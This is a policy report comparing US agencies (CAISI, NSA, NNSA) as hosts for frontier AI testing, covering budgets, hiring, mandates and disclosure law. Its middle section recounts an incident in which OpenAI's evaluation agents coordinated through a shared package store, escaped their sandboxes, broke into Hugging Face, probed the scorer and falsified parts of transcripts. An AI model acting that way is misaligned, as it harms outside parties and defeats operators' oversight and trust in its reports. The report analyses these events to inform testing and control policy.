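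Late budgets lengthen the wait. By late November 2026, the House had passed three of the 12 spending bills for 2027 and the Senate had passed none. The government was running on a stopgap that lasted until December 11 and mostly kept spending at the previous year's level. If Congress let it expire, agencies would face their third funding lapse of the year (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap, lasting until February or March.

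A stopgap funding bill hurts CAISI because its proposed increase has to wait. Security agencies face the same rule, but the White House has asked Congress to exempt some of their programs. For a stopgap lasting until March 31, it requested more than $20 billion to continue building submarines and $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense system. It also requested a $2 billion exception for NASA's moon program. Akin's account of these requests doesn't mention CAISI. The requests are fairly good evidence that defense money is steadier when budgets are late, at least for programs that the president cares about.

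The order also relied on US Tech Force, a hiring program that began in December 2025, to bring in cybersecurity specialists. By June 2026 the program had brought in ten employees in total, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Ten people would make a useful team for one agency, but the order sought to improve cybersecurity across the whole government.

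### Layoffs, furloughs and changes at the top

The NNSA's importance didn't protect its staff in 2025. In February the Energy Department dismissed some of the agency's probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. The department said it dismissed fewer than 50 people, while press accounts reported as many as about 350. It reversed most of the dismissals within days, but managers had trouble reaching people whose work email they had already cut off.

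News reports in February suggested that NIST might lose about 500 people, including many at CAISI. NIST dismissed only about 70 probationary employees in early March, but the reports alone gave a researcher with other offers a reason to leave.

The quick reversal at the NNSA suggests that the government recognizes its mistakes faster when nuclear weapons are involved. But the people at risk in both places were recent hires, who make up most of a new AI unit. A first-year AI tester at the NNSA would have been at risk even though the agency's budget was growing.

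Authorized positions in NIST's main research account fell 8 percent, from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. Over the same period, the work NIST expected from that staff rose slightly, from the equivalent of 2,218 full-time employees to 2,281, so many of the positions it gave up were probably already empty. AI positions, however, rose from 81 to 93.

During the shutdown in the fall of 2025, the NNSA furloughed about 1,400 of its federal employees on October 20 and kept fewer than 400 at work. The contractors who run the weapons laboratories could continue for a while on money they already had. A model tester employed by Los Alamos would have been less likely to be furloughed than one employed directly by the NNSA, at least for the first weeks.

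During a funding lapse, an agency can keep employees on the job if their work protects life or property. An NSA analyst tracking an intrusion would probably qualify, but a scientist designing a benchmark for next year's models might not, at any agency. A security mission therefore protects urgent work more than research, which includes much of AI testing.

The NSA has had its own upheaval. In April 2025 President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who had led both the NSA and Cyber Command for little more than a year. An acting director then ran the agency into 2026. The NSA also planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian positions in 2025, largely through voluntary departures, which is up to 7 percent of its workforce if it employs about 30,000 people. Its current director plans to reorganize the agency.

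Voluntary departures may do disproportionate harm to AI testing. A manager who chooses whom to dismiss can protect a rare specialist, but a buyout appeals most to people who can easily find another job, including machine learning researchers. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many of those who left worked on AI.

CAISI lost a director within days of his appointment in 2026, so its leadership has been no steadier than the security agencies'. But the events of 2025 at both the NSA and the NNSA resulted from decisions by the administration or a budget fight in Congress. Moving CAISI to either agency wouldn't have protected it from such decisions or fights.

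### Who can hire the testers

Neither the NSA nor the NNSA publishes how many of its staff test frontier models, so a direct comparison with CAISI isn't possible. CAISI is small by international standards. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is also part of a civilian department, has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its budget, according to Transformer. A civilian agency can therefore have a large budget if its government chooses to provide one.

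In its budget request, NIST asks for 34 new posts at CAISI, including five AI evaluations scientists, five AI research scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Most of the research posts would pay $143,913 or $169,279, and the three administrative posts would pay $77,771.

Benefits add about 37 percent to those salaries in NIST's figures, so a scientist on the lower salary costs about $197,000 a year. If CAISI spent its whole $10 million appropriation on such scientists, it could employ about 50, with nothing left for computers, travel or contractors. Under the proposed increase, salaries and benefits would take only about a third of the $16 million, and most of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment, communications and other services.

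Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI could use more money, and that the experts it needs could easily earn more in private companies. He suggested hiring them for "tours of duty", limited periods of public service before they return to industry. That might work for someone who wants to spend two years testing unreleased models and doesn't need the government to match her salary. Some people evidently join CAISI for the work itself. It already employs Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its technical talent as widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington.

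The security agencies have somewhat freer rules on hiring and pay. Civilians in the Defense Department's intelligence agencies belong to a separate personnel system, which lets the NSA hire outside the ordinary competitive process and pay more for scarce technical skills. NIST also has flexibility because it places staff in broad pay bands instead of the government's usual grades. Neither can pay close to what a leading AI company does. The contractors that run the national laboratories have the most freedom.

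The pay gap with industry will probably widen in 2027. Trump plans to freeze most federal workers' pay at 2026 levels in January, according to *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill* (Heckman, 2026). The Senate's draft defense bill, by contrast, would fund a 3.6 percent raise for members of the armed forces, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. That raise would help the NSA keep its uniformed staff, but few machine learning researchers serve in the military.

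A civilian host's clearest advantage is in security clearances. A top secret clearance took the government about eight months on average in 2025, and the NSA also gives applicants a polygraph. CAISI needs cleared staff for classified tests too, but new employees can work on unclassified tests while they wait. At the NSA, they usually couldn't start until the process was over, and a good researcher may accept another offer in the meantime.

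The wait for a security clearance is especially awkward for short tours of duty. A researcher who takes a year's leave from a university can't spend the first eight months waiting for a clearance, so she would have to apply long before she knew which models she would be testing. Security agencies therefore suit people who intend to stay for many years. Those people bring continuity and knowledge of foreign adversaries, but they may not have trained a frontier model, and the techniques for training one change within the span of most government careers.

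Citizenship requirements further reduce the number of people these agencies can hire. The government rarely gives security clearances to foreigners, and many machine learning researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. Ordinary civil service jobs also generally go to citizens, so this gives CAISI only a limited advantage. The national laboratories can employ foreign nationals for some unclassified research, so a laboratory might be able to hire a specialist whom neither CAISI nor the NSA could.

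## Which risks fall outside these agencies' missions?

Neither of President Trump's June 2026 directives on AI assigns the NSA, the Energy Department or the Pentagon to test commercial models for biological or chemical weapons risks. The directives also don't require anyone to check whether a commercial model tends to escape its operators' control. CAISI covers some of these risks under its own mandate, but no one is clearly responsible for loss of control. That became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without being told to.

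### Who has a duty to do what

Most of the duties in force in late 2026 come from the White House's executive order on commercial models (Executive Order 14409) and its memorandum on military and intelligence AI (Memorandum 11). The rest come from what departments have published about their own roles.

| Risk | Agency with an explicit duty | Source of the duty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
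| Hacking | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA; CAISI for unclassified tests | Executive Order 14409; CAISI's Commerce Department mandate | Models that developers choose to share |
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA, though neither directive names it | The Energy Department's description of the NNSA's role | Models that developers choose to share |
| Biological | CAISI; neither directive names a security agency | CAISI's Commerce Department mandate | Unclassified tests of models that developers choose to share |
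| Chemical | CAISI; neither directive names a security agency | CAISI's Commerce Department mandate | Unclassified tests of models that developers choose to share |
| Theft of model weights | NSA, Defense Department, Energy Department and Director of National Intelligence | Memorandum 11 | Companies that want help |
| Loss of control | National security agencies, for their own AI; neither directive names one for commercial models | Memorandum 11 | AI that those agencies adopt |
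| Harm to consumers or civil rights | Heads of national security agencies, for their own use of AI; neither directive names one for commercial models | Memorandum 11 | Government use only |

The NNSA's duty has a weaker basis than the NSA's, because Trump replaced the Biden memorandum that assigned it. Trump also ordered a classified annex to Memorandum 11, due by September 3, 2026. People without access to the annex can't rule out that it restores the nuclear duty or gives the biological and chemical duties to a security agency.

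The government has biologists who could test models, as Los Alamos did with OpenAI, so the gap in biology is mostly about who is assigned the work. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes CAISI as one of the main ways the government can reduce the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons. It also notes that a section on AI threats in Memorandum 11 mentions security officials but not CAISI. CAISI, the office with the clearest biological mandate, therefore has no stated role in the president's plan for AI and national security.

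Trump told the military and intelligence agencies not to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and made commanders and agency heads accountable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, thinks these civil rights protections aren't enough. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the Biden memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and set minimum precautions for others, and that Trump's Memorandum 11 has no equivalent. But Trump asked officials to write a governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, so they may have since restored some of those precautions.

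Protecting customers from faulty commercial chatbots falls outside these agencies' missions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that deceive their customers, whether or not AI is involved, but such cases usually come after the harm and don't require anyone to test a model.

Six technology companies made broader promises in the White House Accord of September 29, 2026. They agreed to use internal controls covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent their models from gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The accord's list of risks is better than the executive order's, but the accord is voluntary, and the companies police themselves with help from outside auditors.

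Trump then formed a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due in about February 2027. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders as the Director of National Intelligence, the FTC chairman, the Pentagon's Emil Michael and the head of the government's personnel office. The group could propose who should take on the missing duties, but its announced job is coordination, and it has no testing program of its own.

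### What a hacking test leaves out

In a typical hacking test, the tester gives a model a program with a flaw, asks the model to exploit it, and counts how often it succeeds. This measures capability, which is what the model can do when asked, but not propensity, which is how likely the model is to do something nobody asked for. A mediocre model might often try to break into systems unprompted, even if a highly skilled one never strays from its task.

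To test propensity, someone has to give the model an ordinary job that is difficult or impossible to do honestly, leave a forbidden shortcut available, and see whether the model takes it. OpenAI did this by accident on May 8, 2026, when it gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete that relied on online files, though the agent had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion, the agent tried to get online by attacking one of the company's internal services, but the attack failed. A hacking benchmark wouldn't have included this task, because filling in a spreadsheet has nothing to do with hacking.

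An agency's mandate affects which tests it builds. In Executive Order 14409, Trump asked for a process "to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". Officials who follow that wording will choose tasks with a clear success rate. If an agent cheats, they will probably treat it as a measurement error and fix the test, whereas a team responsible for loss of control would treat the cheating as its most important result.

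A hacking test also makes misbehavior harder to recognize, since the agents are supposed to attack something. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. On-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run could continue.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it has exploited a flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are closed environments with no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from a store they all shared.

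OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks in ExploitGym, and some were probably impossible. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be unusually persistent. Agents that couldn't find an honest solution began looking for a way to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in the package store. They started leaving each other messages there in the names of folders they created. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of those the agents discussed.

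OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, including some that recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

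The agents worked out within hours how to generate the flags. They held back because they believed, apparently wrongly, that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for not using the intended flaw. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes the motive as a search for the answers. METR's account is more worrying for testers, because an agent trying to fool its examiner has a reason to tamper with the evidence. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified parts.

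On July 9 an agent used an unknown flaw in the package store to get past OpenAI's network controls. Agents then found Hugging Face passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13 the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and four days later OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents.

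Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings. Agents had found a way onto the internet by May 26, and an OpenAI team noticed the forbidden access and the messages around that time. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the package store. They shut it down and fixed the flaws they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The executives in charge of incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were working together.

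For the independent investigation, the three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They didn't check OpenAI's account of its own response, so the history of missed warnings rests mainly on the company's word. But OpenAI had little reason to invent failures that made it look careless.

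### Would a government test have caught it?

A pre-release hacking test by the NSA would have added little to what OpenAI already knew. The test would probably have found that the main model was very good at hacking, and OpenAI might have built a stronger sandbox as a result. But the company already knew the model was capable, because it was running its own hacking test when the intrusion happened.

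The NSA's 30-day window also opens too late, because it starts only when a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A developer can ask the government about a model still under development, but OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to do so for a prototype. Any test triggered by a release would miss harm that the model does inside the company before then.

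A hacking test could have caught the behavior if the testers had watched how the agents worked as well as whether they succeeded. OpenAI found that the models were very open in their written reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer, so a tester assigned to look for deception would have found plenty of evidence. The size of the test would also have mattered. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a few percent joined the message board. If the NSA had run a few dozen, each on its own computer, the agents might never have found each other.

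A nuclear test wouldn't have helped, because the agents in July were trying to pass what amounted to a computer science exam.

A buyer's test would probably have missed the problem too. A military customer could not have tested the research prototype, because it wasn't for sale. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced those attacks by a factor of more than 100.

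That is reassuring for customers, but it makes the tendency very hard for a buyer to detect. Suppose a model attacks outside systems in 10 percent of runs in the laboratory and in 0.1 percent as a finished product. A buyer who ran the product 100 times would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no attack. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than it allows customers' agents to, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

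The case can't show how any of these agencies would perform, because none of them tested the models beforehand. OpenAI had far better access than a government tester would have and still missed the danger, so a broader mandate wouldn't guarantee success. But it would give an agency a reason to build the propensity test before an incident.

METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies did things their users didn't want, such as escaping from test environments or inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and study their training data. Neither June directive assigns a federal agency to lead or review such investigations.

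### Do the agencies already work on control?

The security agencies' work on loss of control goes beyond their testing duties. In Memorandum 11, Trump requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action when needed. He also tells the agencies to prioritize research on these qualities.

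These requirements have some force, because agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. But they apply only to AI that the government uses, so a developer that sells only to the public, or keeps a model in its own laboratory, has no obligations under them. The research is meant to serve the agencies' missions and depends on funding from Congress.

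The government could still influence other models through what it buys. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues this in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, in which he and Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, assess the memorandum separately. Nguyen thinks that what governments and businesses buy in the next three years will determine which companies operate at scale, and on whose terms. If a developer learns to make a military model easier to control, it may well use the same method in its commercial models. Research on control could spread this way even though nobody requires it, but a safeguard that exists only in the military's version would not.

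Trump also used "control" in a second sense, meaning that contracts should prevent any company from disabling or significantly changing an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. In July, OpenAI contained its agents by shutting down the models and locking away their weights. Under such contracts, a developer might not be able to do the same if a model in military use began acting on its own, so the military itself would have to notice the problem and stop the model. That gives the Pentagon a strong reason to become good at detecting loss of control, at least in its own systems.

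In spring 2026 the NSA also joined CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in publishing guidance on AI agents, including those used outside the government (CISA, 2026). The guidance covers agents in critical infrastructure and defense, and includes risks from the agents' own behavior (Edwards, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, 2026). The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually and keeping people in charge of them. They also advise developers to make clear which instructions take priority and to use several layers of controls (Covington, *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026). The guidance is useful to a power company that wants to use an agent, but it doesn't require anyone to test the underlying model.

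### What the October 2026 practices add

The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued on October 16, 2026, come closest to addressing the problem at OpenAI. The Vanguard USA reported that the agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, particularly "pre-deployment" systems with reduced safeguards. That description fits the research prototype very well and covers models that a release-based test would miss.

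National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices for five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Several of them address decisions that OpenAI got wrong:

- Operators should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their controls frequently. OpenAI had given many agents the same password to a shared package store.
- When an agent does something unexpected, operators should shut it down automatically, pause similar agents and check whether those agents were involved. In June, OpenAI's staff let the run continue.
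- Before restarting, operators should replay the incident to find out whether the improved controls would have stopped it. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package store.

The last practice might not have been enough, because the agents used a different flaw in July. Removing the shared store would have been safer than replaying the earlier attack. The agencies also wrote the practices after the intrusion, when it was easier to see which precautions were missing.

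Reporting could have made more difference. The agencies want reports of near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Under that definition, the failed attack in May might have counted as a near miss, and the agents' later access to the internet looks like a full incident. If the practices had existed and OpenAI had followed them, the government could have known about the behavior weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

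However, developers can ignore all ten practices. National Law Review expects them to become a standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could matter in a lawsuit. That seems plausible, but courts will take years to decide, and developers will train many more models before then.

The practices also offer little to organizations harmed by AI agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 cases of unauthorized actions that four leading developers disclosed between July and October. About half affected an outside party, and none of those victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The executive has a commercial interest in stressing the danger, but he is right that the practices are written for developers, although they include notifying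 the organizations that developers' agents have harmed and sharing a timeline with them.

NIST is considering adding a part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that cause harm to its main incident guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The new part would cover cases that involve no break-in, such as an AI agent giving a patient the wrong dose.

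*AI Incident Response* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) explains that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan had assigned the work on incident response to NIST, including CAISI. The NSA joined a project that a civilian agency was already leading, so the October practices don't show that loss of control belongs to the NSA's mission.

### Is a narrow mission good enough?

It is better for an agency to perform a narrow function well than to be assigned a broad one it doesn't perform. CAISI has about $10 million a year to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and foreign models, which isn't enough to cover them all thoroughly. The NNSA kept to one subject and spent about a year testing Claude with real weapons knowledge. A narrow duty is also easier to enforce. Congress can ask the NSA whether its hacking benchmark exists and how many models it has tested, whereas an agency told to "make AI safe" could claim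 progress for years.

Nguyen writes of military AI that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". He supports the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies building their own test range, methods and staff, but doesn't suggest that they test for every danger to the public.

This is a strong argument for letting the NSA run its hacking benchmark, but a weaker one for moving all of CAISI's work there. If the NSA took over CAISI's staff and kept its current mission, the government could get a better hacking test but lose its only explicit duty to test commercial models for biological and chemical risks. Congress could prevent that loss by widening the NSA's mission, as Gottheimer and Lawler propose, but the agency would then lose some of the advantages of a narrow mission.

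A narrow test can also give people false confidence. If a company announced that its model had scored below the NSA's threshold, many customers would conclude that the government considered it safe, even though the NSA had tested only its hacking skills. The agency could reduce this risk by stating what it hadn't tested.

Testers also need somewhere to send findings outside their own subject. Biden's memorandum required agencies to share their test results with CAISI, but that duty ended when Trump replaced the memorandum. An NSA tester who notices an agent falsifying its transcript can still tell the developer or call a colleague at CAISI. Neither directive requires her to, and the falsified transcript wouldn't change the model's hacking score.

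## How much would the public and Congress learn?

If the NSA tested a frontier model, the public would learn only what the agency chose to announce. CAISI is free to publish much more, but in June 2026 the White House told it to stop releasing model assessments, and it doesn't appear to have started again. Some members of Congress can see far more than the public, though mostly in private.

### What the law lets each agency withhold

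Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if only part of a document is exempt, it must release the rest. The four exemptions that matter most for model tests cover classified information (Exemption 1), information that another statute protects (Exemption 3), confidential business information (Exemption 4), and internal advice and drafts (Exemption 5).

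Suppose CAISI, the NSA and the NNSA each write a report on an imaginary model called Heron. CAISI could withhold anything classified, its internal advice, and whatever Heron's developer had told it in confidence. It would find it harder to withhold its own test scores as business information, because FOIA's Exemption 4 covers information a company supplies, not results the government produces itself. Someone who requested CAISI's report might therefore eventually get a copy with some pages blacked out.

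The NSA could withhold its whole report, even if none of it was classified. Under section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, no law can require the agency to disclose its organization, functions, activities or details of its staff. Courts accept section 6 as grounds for withholding information under Exemption 3. The NSA only has to show that the information concerns its activities, whereas an agency using Exemption 1 has to explain how releasing the information could damage national security.

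The NSA can even refuse to say whether a report exists. After Google announced in 2010 that hackers in China had attacked it, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the NSA for its correspondence with the company. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any, and in 2012 the D.C. Circuit ruled that it didn't have to. The request concerned the side of the agency that protects computer systems, which now includes the AI Security Center. The NSA would probably also refuse to confirm or deny that Heron's developer had given it access.

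Section 6 doesn't forbid the NSA from publishing, and the agency regularly issues security advice, including the October 2026 practices on agents that escape their controls. But outsiders have almost no way to make it release information it wants to withhold.

The NNSA's report would raise a different problem because restricted data about nuclear weapons is secret from its creation and also falls under Exemption 3. If Heron had described a weapons component correctly, the NNSA would have to remove the description from any public version. It might also have to remove the score, because anyone who knew that Heron had answered a particular question correctly could ask it the same question and have a confirmed nuclear secret. Most classified documents come up for automatic declassification after 25 years, but restricted data stays secret until officials decide that publishing it would pose no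 undue risk.

The NNSA could still publish a general conclusion, such as whether Heron gave a nonexpert any meaningful help. It turned weapons knowledge into a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff could read, which was harder.

The CDAO has no equivalent of section 6 covering all its work. It would have to rely on classification and the exemptions for business information and internal advice, but these could still cover most of a report on a military model.

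### Why CAISI stopped publishing

In early June 2026, days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, who was then the National Cyber Director and advised the president on cybersecurity. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times, that cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models and share its results inside the government.

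Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others were annoyed because they thought the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI until the order was complete. That looks more like an effort to control the message than to protect secrets, since the announcement contained no test results.

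OpenAI told administration officials that CAISI was important and should keep its powers. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He wanted the NSA involved in testing too, with CAISI working alongside it and publishing "to the extent possible".

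CAISI had never promised to publish its results. Its original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI published because its leaders chose to, so the White House could stop publication without changing any law or contract.

Five months later, CAISI still wasn't publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In August, Congress had begun asking why. Two former officials told the AP that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften or bury unwelcome findings, while others think the connection could bring CAISI more attention and money.

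NIST's November draft on measuring uplift covers only methods, so it doesn't show that CAISI is again allowed to publish its findings on particular models. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has since replaced Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. It isn't clear whether she will lift the restriction.

The halt in CAISI's publishing weakens the case for keeping tests in a civilian agency, because CAISI's civilian status didn't protect its reports. But CAISI and the NSA still aren't equal on disclosure. An official could allow CAISI to publish again at any time, and meanwhile someone who requests its records can ask a court to review what it withholds. Someone requesting NSA records would have to overcome section 6 of the National Security Agency Act, which protects information about the agency's activities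 from disclosure.

### An unclassified framework that nobody can read

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but was still keeping it secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). One unnamed official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

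Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had asked on August 7 for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the framework. It sent its requests to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and sued all four on September 1. It didn't sue the NSA, where section 6 would have been a serious obstacle.

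Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that Trump classified only the benchmark. Section 3 of the order doesn't call for secrecy about the 30-day access period or the way officials choose trusted partners. The White House has also shown the framework to selected companies, which would be odd if it were classified. This reading of the order is convincing, but it doesn't settle the case, because the government can use other exemptions to withhold an unclassified document.

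The lawyers also explain that timing matters because California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and new models were already going through the review. Releasing the rules a year later wouldn't help anyone make those decisions.

Press accounts cited in the lawsuit give a rough idea of the framework. The framework apparently leaves unclear how advanced or how risky a closed model must be to be covered. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model. During the review, the company would hold it in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log each use. These details come from unnamed people who had heard about White House meetings, so they may be incomplete.

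The lawsuit soon produced 132 pages from the science office. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything. Unsurprisingly, the pages confirmed that the president's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government in September. But the National Cyber Director's office later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government doesn't appear to have published the AI testing framework since.

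Critics of this secrecy come from both left and right. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, signed a letter asking Trump to release the framework (ARI 2026). They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but warned that showing the rules only to the largest AI companies could give those companies an advantage over smaller developers.

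### Who can still look inside

Hickok writes in Tech Policy Press that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. She says it also provides no way to obtain the benchmark's criteria or results through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). She contrasts the order with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and outsiders can eventually review its records.

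The order adds no oversight. But a president can't use an executive order to cancel FOIA, and Congress and the GAO can investigate without his invitation, although their powers are limited inside a secret agency.

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the best access to the NSA. By law, the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They could ask how many models the NSA had tested and read the results. The NSA might answer that testing a commercial product isn't an intelligence activity, but it would be unwise to refuse committees that help set its budget.

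The committees do most of this work in closed session, and members can't freely repeat what they hear. A senator who learned that the NSA had missed a serious flaw in Heron couldn't describe it at a press conference or show the report to a university researcher. She would have to rely on cleared staff, few of whom are likely to have tested a frontier model. The Senate has a procedure for releasing classified information over the president's objection, but senators have been extremely reluctant to use it.

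The armed services committees oversee the CDAO, the NSA as part of the Defense Department, and the NNSA's weapons programs. They write the annual defense authorization act, so they can require an agency to write a report and provide an unclassified version. But a small testing program has to compete with wars, ships and military pay for their attention.

CAISI answers to the committees that handle science and commerce, which do most of their work in public. They can show an unclassified report to outside experts and ask them whether the test was sound. If CAISI's work moved to the NSA, these committees would lose much of their claim to oversee it.

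Inspectors general investigate agencies from within. The NSA and the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments each have one. They are well suited to checking a model test because they can read classified files, interview testers and find out whether managers changed a result. But the Defense Secretary can stop his department's inspector general from investigating intelligence and other sensitive matters if he thinks national security requires it, though he must tell Congress why. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with the Defense Department's in January 2025.

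The GAO can audit CAISI, the CDAO and the Energy Department, and it often publishes an unclassified version of a sensitive report. It has more trouble with intelligence agencies. The Justice Department has long argued that overseeing them is a job for the intelligence committees, and the GAO can't sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. A benchmark for American companies' models is hard to describe as foreign intelligence, so the GAO would have a reasonable claim to audit it, though it might still need a committee's support to get access.

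Oversight becomes even harder when the White House itself makes the decisions. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, written in 2021, argues that the National Cyber Director only advises the president and has no significant legal authority of his own. This limits what Congress can demand from him, because presidents can claim that advice to them is confidential. The article also concludes that FOIA doesn't apply to his office, but that looks doubtful now, since the office has been answering Protect Democracy's FOIA requests. The confidentiality claim could matter for CAISI if its staff do report to the White House, because a finding that Congress could once have requested from the Commerce Department might become part of the president's confidential advice.

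### The case for secrecy

A good test report can be dangerous to publish. If Heron found a flaw in the software that runs power plants, a full account would show attackers where to look before the plants had fixed it. Even after the fix, the prompts that got around Heron's safeguards might work on the developer's next model. By contrast, the government shares the results of car crash tests, to which the Associated Press compares model testing, with the public without helping anyone cause a crash.

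The NSA has another reason to be cautious, because publishing its benchmark could reveal which attacks American defenders can detect. Keeping any test secret also protects its validity, since developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

Developers also need to trust the tester. A leak about a model they had lent without its safeguards could reveal their plans to competitors or show criminals what the model can do. Testing is voluntary, so a company that expected its worst results to appear in the press could decline to take part, and then neither the public nor the government would learn anything. This argument would be weaker if Congress made testing mandatory, although companies would probably still be less open with a tester they didn't trust.

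These are good reasons to protect exploits, prompts, test questions and business secrets, but not to withhold the number of models the government has tested. De Mooy sensibly argues that officials should classify specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

### What Britain published about Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian body, has shown that a government can publish a useful evaluation of an AI model's hacking abilities without giving hackers instructions. In April 2026 it released its results for Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still limiting the model to selected organizations.

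The institute reported that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of its expert-level hacking tasks. It also tested whether the model could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would have taken a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

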